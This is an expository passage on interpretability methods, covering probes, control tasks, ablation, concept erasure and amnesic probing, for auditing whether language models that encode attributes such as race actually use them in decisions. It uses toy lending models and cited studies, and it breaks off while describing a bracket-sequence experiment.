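# Does a model that represents an attribute use it in its decisions?

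## What it means to represent an attribute and to use it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers often find that a network's internal activity contains information about an attribute that does not appear in its outputs. An attribute is a property of the input or of the person it describes, such as an applicant's race, a patient's sex, or whether a statement is true. Finding an attribute inside the network does not show whether it affects the network's decisions.

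Suppose a bank screens mortgage applications with a language model. The forms do not ask for race, but an auditor who inspects the model's internals finds that applicants' race can be inferred from them, perhaps because names indicate it. The auditor still has to determine whether race affects who gets a loan. The answer matters legally because US discrimination law has one standard for intent and another for effect.

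In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied almost exactly this case. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on credit score, income, loan size and everything else except whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approved the two groups at equal rates. But the average difference between its internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers added an enlarged copy of that difference back into the middle of the network, the model reversed nearly all of its decisions in some conditions. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about bias depending on whether they examined the approval rates or the internals.

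A model can also use an attribute without mentioning it in its reasoning. In a loan-approval task in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B shifted in favour of minority applicants, but the models' written reasoning did not mention race. So a model's own account of its decision is a poor substitute for testing whether it used the attribute.

### Layers, activations and directions

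A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running list and adds its results to it. Information that an early layer adds can therefore remain readable many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

A list of 4,000 activations is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each activation, and the weighted sum of the activations gives the point's position along that direction. Attributes often correspond to directions. To find a direction for race, Tripathy and Buckmann took each pair of applications, subtracted the activations for the White-associated name from those for the Black-associated name, and averaged the differences over all the pairs.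 Credit score and income are the same within each pair, so they largely cancel out, and the average difference points from one group towards the other.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) treats the network as two parts, split at the layer under study. The upstream part turns the input into activations, and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. The activations at that layer can encode an attribute even if the downstream part doesn't respond to it.

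Researchers use several methods to investigate whether a model's decisions respond to an attribute. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the model's activations. Removal, or ablation, deletes a component or a direction from the activations and lets the model continue. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, often at more than its natural strength. With matched pairs, the tester submits two inputs that differ only in a cue to the attribute, such as a name, and compares the decisions without altering the activations.

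### Three claims that are easy to run together

These tests support different conclusions, and a sentence like "the model knows the applicant's race" blurs them. An auditor might mean any of the following:

1. The attribute is decodable. A separately trained classifier can predict it from the activations.
2. The attribute can change the output. Some alteration of its representation makes the model answer differently.
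3. The model uses the attribute. Its representation changes outputs on the inputs the model actually receives.

An attribute can be decodable from a model's activations without visibly affecting its output. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plotted the activations for 3,000 patients of a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. The activations differed by sex along the axis on which they varied most, and by race mainly along the third and fourth axes. The model's disease scores showed no obvious pattern by either attribute, which the paper takes as a sign that neither is relevant to detecting disease. This evidence is suggestive, but a scatter plot can easily hide a modest shift in the scores.

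Okamoto and Sarti (2026) give a sharper measurement in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They had Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers, play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research study. The characters had four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and none stated any credentials. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference in activations at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score was 0.01 at layer 8 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards, but by layer 40 the probe's accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

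Part of that late rise is due to the design, since a difference added close to the last layer has fewer layers in which to fade. The evidence is also limited to one model and 28 conversations. The result at layer 8 is harder to explain away, but it shows only that this copy of the information, at this point in the network, had almost no effect. Later layers may still have derived the partner's expertise again from the conversation. The low probe accuracy at layer 40 is a reminder that a failed probe does not show that a layer is unimportant.

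An intervention that changes the output may not show that the model uses the attribute, because it can push the network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a single direction can switch on a dormant pathway, which can change the output but hardly varies in normal operation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes an example from their results. Patching one such direction cut the model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while patching the whole component that contained the direction gave a figure of −8%. If the network relied on that direction, patching the whole component should have had a comparable effect. Researchers disagree about how much such effects can tell us, and some hold that they are still meaningful.

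An intervention may also change a model's output by disturbing the network rather than by altering the attribute. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the cue influenced the answer. The paper then tested whether the models used the cue again when explaining their answers. In the most promising case, a direction recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a clear effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. Most of the apparent evidence about the cue therefore showed only that the model is sensitive to intervention. Eftekharizadeh also limits what a failed test can show, concluding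 only that use of the tested pathway is "not established" and that the model may still use other pathways.

### Carrying information and having a function

Philosophers of science had made a similar distinction about brains. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, the activity probably represents that information. In one of their examples, classifiers decode motion from brain scans better in the primary visual cortex than in an area called MT, even though most cells in MT encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to it. The classifiers seem to rely on a bias in the responses that has little to do with how these regions encode motion.

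Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the point by imagining that someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, because nothing in the pond uses it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea treats that missing part as essential. In the family of theories he describes, representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to serve a task or function. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A rat's brain could encode the texture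 of a maze's walls in an easily decodable form even if texture doesn't help the rat find the way out. A state can also be both useful and usable yet play no causal part in behaviour, and this case matters more for an audit.

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", while philosophers tend to reserve the word for information that the system exploits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also points out this difference. In the philosophers' sense, a model that represents race uses it almost by definition. Whether the model uses it is an open question only in the looser sense, where a representation of race is whatever part of the activations carries information about race.

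Harding makes the stricter sense testable. She proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent the property. Her test for use is whether the output would get worse, by the standards of the task, if a researcher reduced the information about the property available to the downstream part of the system and left the activations otherwise unchanged. Reducing that information is hard because nobody knows exactly how the downstream part decodes it, and the rest is hard to leave unchanged because the same activations carry information about many properties, so deleting one tends to damage others.

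For an audit, the requirement that the output get worse is also too narrow. If a lender's model marks down one group for no good reason, deleting group membership should make its decisions better, so by Harding's test the model would not be using membership to perform its task. But a change in either direction matters to the people the model turned down, so an audit should count any effect the representation has on the output.

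*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's criteria on other grounds. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less explanatory, and that the condition about misrepresentation is unnecessary. This may well be right as a theory of representation, but the loss of generality matters less to an auditor, who is always asking about one model making one kind of decision.

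On the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt, one variable directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. This corresponds to the claim that an attribute can change the output. For a model to use the attribute, differences in it among real applicants must also change the output.

### Four toy models

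Four miniature lending models make these differences exact. Each one computes three numbers from an application, which play the part of activations. The first, *q*, is the applicant's credit quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, *a* and *b*, are internal copies of group membership: both are 0 for an applicant from group 0 and both are 1 for an applicant from group 1. The model combines the numbers into a score *s* and approves the loan when *s* exceeds 0.5. The models differ only in the formula for the score. For an applicant with *q* = 0.6 they give these results:

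| Model | Score | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | *s* = 2*q* | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve |
| Used | *s* = 2*q* − *a* | 1.2, approve | 0.2, deny |
| Cancelled | *s* = 2*q* − *a* + *b* | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve |
| Backed up | *s* = 2*q* − max(*a*, *b*) | 1.2, approve | 0.2, deny |

Group membership is perfectly decodable in all four, since a probe can read it directly from *a*, but only Used and Backed up treat the two groups differently. In Cancelled, membership enters the formula twice with opposite signs, so it has no effect on the total. In Backed up, the formula subtracts the larger of the two copies, so either copy alone imposes the full penalty.

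How often the penalty causes a rejection depends on who applies. In Used and Backed up, an applicant needs a score above 0.5 to get the loan. The score is 2*q* for group 0 and 2*q* − 1 for group 1, so the credit quality *q* must exceed 0.25 for group 0 and 0.75 for group 1. At *q* = 0.8 both get the loan, with scores of 1.6 and 0.6. An auditor who tried only strong applications and recorded only whether they were approved would find nothing wrong with either model, which is why the definition of use refers to the inputs that a model actually receives.

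Real networks do things that resemble both Cancelled and Backed up. Tripathy and Buckmann think that their mortgage model amplifies the difference between the groups and also learns to suppress that difference's influence on the decision, which is roughly what Cancelled does with two terms. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe evidence that language models do something like Backed up, called self-repair. When researchers delete attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components partly make up for the loss.

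Unused gives every possible applicant the same score as Cancelled does, and Used gives every possible applicant the same score as Backed up does. Comparing decisions therefore cannot distinguish the two models in either pair, no matter how many applicants are compared.

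## Testing whether the attribute can be read from the activations

Group membership can be decoded from the activations of all four toy models, so a probe cannot distinguish between them. Auditors still tend to start with a probe because it takes little compute to train and, if it succeeds, suggests where to intervene in later tests.

### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor has Tripathy and Buckmann's 3,000 mortgage applications. Probing the model for race takes six steps.

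1. Choose a layer and a token position. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and each has its own activations at every layer. Most language models work from left to right, so the activations at the applicant's name cannot reflect an income stated further down. Those at the last token before the answer can draw on the whole form, which makes them a natural choice for studying the decision.
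2. Run the model on every application without changing its weights. Save the activations at the chosen point, with the label 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated one.
3. Split the data. The standard split in Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpretability, is 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. All applications with the same name should go into the same portion.
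4. Fit a logistic regression, the usual linear probe, to the training portion.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test portion.
6. Compare that accuracy with the base rate, which is the score for always guessing the commoner label, and with a similar classifier trained on the text of the applications.

The logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the label is 1:

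*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *c*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *c* is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when *w*·*h* + *c* is 0 and 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts *w* and *c* to give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weights also give a direction that later tests can remove or add.

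Accuracy on the training portion is very weak evidence that the attribute can be read from the activations, because with 4,000 activations and 2,400 training applications, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Accuracy on the test portion is informative, but with 300 applications a useless probe could easily score anywhere from 44% to 56%. If an auditor tries dozens of layers and reports the best test accuracy, that figure will also be inflated by luck. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the layer on the validation portion and using the test portion only once.

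The base rate is 50% here because the groups are the same size. If 85% of the applicants were White, a probe that always predicted "White" would be right 85% of the time.

To see what the model has contributed, the auditor can compare the probe with a classifier fit to the raw text, such as a logistic regression on counts of the words in each application. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score shows little more than that race can be predicted from the words in the applications. But when no name in the test portion appeared in the training portion, counts of whole names are useless. A probe that still succeeds must be relying on associations between names and groups that the model learned in its own training.

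Names carry a lot of information about race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had language models infer race from names in the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. An input that includes a person's name can therefore reveal their race even if the form doesn't ask for it.

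### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, and it can find patterns that no weighted sum can express. But because the probe is so flexible, an auditor who sees a high score can't easily tell whether the model had already computed the attribute or the probe learned to compute it from other information in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising labels. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these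 labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

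The probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe could memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer restored much of the selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy.

In the mortgage audit, the equivalent control would assign each name a random label and use it for every application with that name. If the test portion contains only new names, no probe can beat chance on this control. Keeping all applications with the same name in the same portion of the data therefore already guards against a probe that memorises names.

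Another reason to use linear probes is that the components of the next layer also begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they could easily extract whatever a linear probe can. But linear probes miss some information. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and the best nonlinear one reached 93.9%.

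Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity altogether. They argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates what the activations contain. They also see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, because memorising is part of knowing a language.

A further problem with control tasks is that the score on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly make the random labels easier to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are harder to recognise there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe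 that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective by the paper's other tests, and questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) replaces the random labels with ones that have a structure like that of the real ones. The paper studies a language model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, where the training text showed only the grid's initial and final states. One probe is trained to recover the states in between, and another to recover the states that would have occurred if the commands had meant something else. If the altered states are no harder to learn, higher accuracy on the real ones must come from what the model learned. This control is more convincing than random labels, but it requires knowing exactly how the data were generated, which an auditor of loan applications doesn't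 know.

The best probe depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A linear probe with a control is better evidence that the attribute is present in an accessible form. To claim that the attribute is missing, the auditor should try the strongest probes available. Selectivity remains in use despite the objections. For example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to measure how decodable a concept is.

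### What else a probe might detect

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which may not be the attribute. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe for mentions of France. If most of the texts that mention France also mention Paris, the probe may learn to detect Paris instead. Testing the probe on texts that mention France but not Paris can reveal this.

The labels in the mortgage example come from names, so even a probe that works on new names has learned only which names are typical of each group. It may fail on a Black applicant whose name is common among White Americans. Lists of such names can be very selective. Because many first names occur in several groups, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started with the 1,000 most frequent names for each group and kept the 40 most distinctive. Distinctive names are suitable for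 testing how a model reacts to a strong cue, but a probe trained on them would probably look more accurate than it would be on ordinary applicants.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined what probes for race pick up in three language models. The probes read the final layer, averaged over all tokens, and identified which of four groups a toxic statement was about with about 75% accuracy. The researchers then checked which words were most strongly linked to each probe's direction. For Latino people, these included "Mexico" and "Colombia". For clinical notes that indicated race only through a patient's language or country of origin, the words linked to White patients in Llama-3.1-8B included "Russia", "Kremlin" and "Putin". Such a direction might identify a Russian immigrant but miss most White Americans.

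The wording of the prompts can matter just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find them by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on ordinary prompts, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did for race. Noël kept the tasks identical and changed only the wording around them. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity was only 0.37 when the wording differed. Differences in surface form also made the standard test examples easy to separate, so directions with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. An auditor should therefore check that a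 race direction found with one application form also works with another, and with cues other than names.

An auditor who knows what the confound is can build it into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With real loan applications, where race is correlated with postcode, an auditor could shuffle the race labels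 among applicants from the same postcode. A probe that detects only postcode would then do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels.

### Why unused information persists

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs. It does little to remove information that doesn't make them worse, so much of the information in the input remains in the activations. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe on its activations still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than one percentage point below a probe on the first layer of the trained model.

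A network may also retain information about an attribute because the features it needs for its task contain that information. A lending model that uses an applicant's employer or postcode also takes in whatever these reveal about race. Two attributes can even be uncorrelated and still be predicted from the same features. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to classify faces by gender, using photographs in which gender and race were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). A second classifier could infer race from the last hidden layer with 62.18% accuracy, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Its accuracy was still about 61 or 62% when the gender network had seen faces of only one race. The early layers of networks trained for gender and for race were very similar, which suggests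 that both tasks rely on the same basic visual features.

Language researchers had often treated high probe accuracy as evidence of what a model relied on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference with networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then used probes to classify new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

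Much of this information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was again almost the same with and without variation in tense. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed even when the property was of no use for the model's training task. Its design still applies to today's large transformers, although the numbers do not, because the networks tested predate them.

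They also ran an artificial version that used nothing from earlier training. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with narrower layers kept less of this information and did the task equally well. The layers of modern language models are thousands of activations wide, which leaves plenty of room for information they do not need.

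### What a layer can contain

Information theory puts a limit on what probing can discover. Write *A* for the attribute, *X* for the input and *L* for all the activations at one layer. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *L*) is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

*I*(*A*; *L*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *L*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the attribute before the activations are known, and *H*(*A* | *L*) is what remains afterwards. For two groups of equal size, *H*(*A*) is 1 bit. A probe's estimate of the remaining uncertainty can only be too high, apart from sampling error. If the estimate is 0.4 bits in this case, the activations contain at least 0.6 bits about the attribute. A better probe might find more, which is why Pimentel and colleagues favour using the strongest one available.

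The network computes *L* from *X* alone, and processing cannot create information about *A* that *X* lacked. This is the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*A*; *L*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

If different inputs always produce different activations, no information is lost, and the activations contain as much information about the attribute as the inputs do. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. In the mortgage case, a perfect probe would measure how much the application reveals about race, which the auditor could find out without looking inside the model.

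The same reasoning applies between layers. Each layer is computed from the one before, so a later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about race than an earlier one. A probe's accuracy can still rise with depth if the model moves information to the token that the probe reads or puts it into a form that is easier to extract.

Probing can still measure how easily an attribute can be extracted from the activations. This matters because a model's later layers are not perfect probes and can use only what they can extract. Pimentel and colleagues called for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one that includes the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so an attribute that a simple probe can predict counts as more accessible.

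### What a high or a low score permits one to conclude

Suppose the probe for race scores 90% on new names, well above the base rate and the controls. The auditor can conclude that race, or something correlated with it in the test data, can be read from the activations at that layer and position. This may already be a privacy concern, because anyone who obtains the activations could infer applicants' race. But the score does not show that race affects who gets a loan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, considers it proper to use probes to audit for sensitive information, but not to support claims about what the model uses.

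A low score supports a weaker conclusion than a high one, because the information may be at another token or layer, the probe may have had too little data, or the attribute may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. For example, suppose that two activations, *u* and *v*, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that an applicant belongs to group 1 exactly when *u* and *v* differ. The two activations determine the group, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A later layer could recover the group by adding the outputs of two simple units, max(0, *u* − *v*) and max(0, *v* − *u*).

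Real probes also miss information that the activations contain. When Pimentel and colleagues probed the multilingual model BERT for parts of speech in Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty. A probe on simple word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence, left 0.23 bits. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the word vectors, so the shortfall came from the probe and its limited training data.

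One probe can also miss an attribute that another finds. Song and Shmatikov retrained their gender classifier to hide race, which cut the accuracy of inferring race from 62.18% to 53.28%. They then learned a transformation from the censored activations to those of a network trained to recognise race, and accuracy rose to 59.38%. An auditor whose probe scores 52% can report that this kind of probe, with this much data, did not find race at this layer and position. If stronger probes also failed, that would make the absence of race more plausible but would not prove it.

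## Removing the attribute and measuring the change in output

Removal tests whether the later layers use the information that a probe finds. The auditor runs the model on an application and records the decision, then runs it again and deletes the information about race partway through. The remaining layers then run on the altered activations. If that information was affecting the decision, the two decisions should differ. Researchers use the same test on demographic directions in hiring models and on features that track whether a statement is true.

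### Zeroing, averaging and projecting

The simplest way to delete a component, such as an attention head, is to set its output to zero. But zero is not always neutral. In the toy model Used, where *s* = 2*q* − *a*, an applicant with *a* = 0 belongs to group 0, so zeroing *a* makes the model treat everyone as if they were in group 0. Another way is to replace the component's output with its average over many inputs. If the groups are the same size, the average of *a* is 0.5, and the score becomes 2*q* − 0.5 for everyone.

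The choice between zeroing and averaging the attribute can determine whose decision changes. Take two applicants with *q* = 0.4, one from each group. The intact model scores them 0.8 and −0.2 and approves only the applicant from group 0. After zeroing, both score 0.8 and are approved. After averaging, both score 0.3 and are rejected. An auditor who checked only the decisions in group 1 would see an effect with zeroing and none with averaging. Both methods close the gap between the two applicants' scores, so the gap is a better measure than the number of changed decisions in one group.

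A whole component usually carries much besides race, so researchers often delete a single direction instead. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction, and *h* the list of activations. The sum *h*·*v* gives the position of *h* along *v*, and projection subtracts that much of *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

Suppose there are only two activations and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). For an applicant with *h* = (10, 5), the position along *v* is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10*v* = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3). For an applicant with *h* = (7, 1), the position is 5, and subtracting 5*v* = (3, 4) also leaves (4, −3). The two applicants differed only along *v*, so the later layers now receive identical activations for both. To avoid leaving both at an unnatural position of zero along *v*, the auditor can add back the average position, which is 7.5 for these two. Adding 7.5*v* = (4.5, 6)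 puts both at (8.5, 3).

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Deleting one direction may not be enough, because a new probe can often find another direction that predicts the attribute. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repetition:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier relies on.
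3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

The "nullspace" is the part of the activations that has no effect on a classifier's output. Each round keeps only that part.

A newer method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needs one step. It rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the groups have the same averages, any such score therefore also has the same average in each group. The method makes the averages equal with this formula:

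*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of activations and *μ* is its average over all inputs. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only deviations from *μ*, so the overall average does not change. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations of any edit of this linear kind that equalises the averages.

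The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained on that same data will score at chance by construction, so an auditor has to check the removal on new applications.

LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for everyone in group 0, and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for everyone in group 1. The average is 0 in both groups, but the square of the activation equals the group number. The later layers of a neural network are not linear, so they could still respond to an attribute that no linear probe can detect after LEACE.

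Even when an activation has the same average in both groups, it can differ between applicants with the same credit risk. Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are good credit risks, and that after removal one activation equals 1 for good risks and 0 for bad ones, plus 0.6 for anyone in group 1. Its average is 0.8 in both groups. But among good risks it is 1 for group 0 and 1.6 for group 1, so the activation reveals the group once an applicant's credit risk is known. He and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When a yes-or-no attribute is associated with a yes-or-no task label, no edit can make the attribute unpredictable to linear classifiers both overall and within each label, unless it also destroys the linear information about the task. They then applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the attribute that LEACE was meant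 to erase remained partly predictable among images with the same task label.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did much to establish removal as a way to find out which encoded properties a language model uses. They tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, uses grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They used INLP to remove a property from the final layer's activations, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the words it had to predict were visible, so the model was right about 94% of the time before removal.

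Any large change to the activations might reduce accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. If this reduced accuracy as much as removing the attribute did, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the attribute.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
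|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not show how important a property was for word prediction. Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy far above the base rate of about 59%, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. The probe for grammatical relations was the least accurate of the six, but removing those relations hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was only 0.085, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

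That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT has 768 activations per word, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful as removing grammatical relations. If importance is measured as the extra damage beyond the random control, its correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. The result for phrase boundaries is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on comparing properties that required removing very different numbers of directions.

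Even that result applies to only one place in the network. When the researchers hid the words and removed information from earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, around 5 to 7. The model may have finished using them before the final layer. Similarly, an auditor who removes race from the last layer and sees no change has not tested whether race affected the computation earlier.

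Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had deleted more than intended. They gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level or above when they restored parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other useful information too. After they removed parts of speech, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect these errors if the model no longer had information about which kind of word belonged there, and random damage would be less likely to produce them.

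A later replication shows how much the result depends on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. One was detailed parts of speech, where word accuracy was 4.9% after random removal and 14.6% after targeted removal, so by the original rule there was no evidence that the model used the property.

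They then tried LEACE and mean projection, the latter of which removes the directions between each group's average and the average of everything else. For detailed parts of speech, both methods needed to remove 45 directions, compared with 765 for INLP. Accuracy fell to 71.0% with LEACE and 65.4% with mean projection, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is therefore stronger than the INLP replication suggested.

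However, random directions are a lenient control when there are so few of them. A random direction typically accounts for only an average share of the variation in the activations, while directions that separate groups of words may account for much more. A direction fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, is a useful second control.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly how BERT predicts words, so it is hard to tell whether a removal test has given the right answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this difficulty by training small models on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket and match its type.

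The researchers looked for that bracket's identity in the models' activations, along with two other properties, depth and distance. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and 64 activations per token in the main experiments. The sequences used 20 to 40 types of bracket. The researchers measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, and the models trained on the harder versions of the task got over 99.8% of them right.

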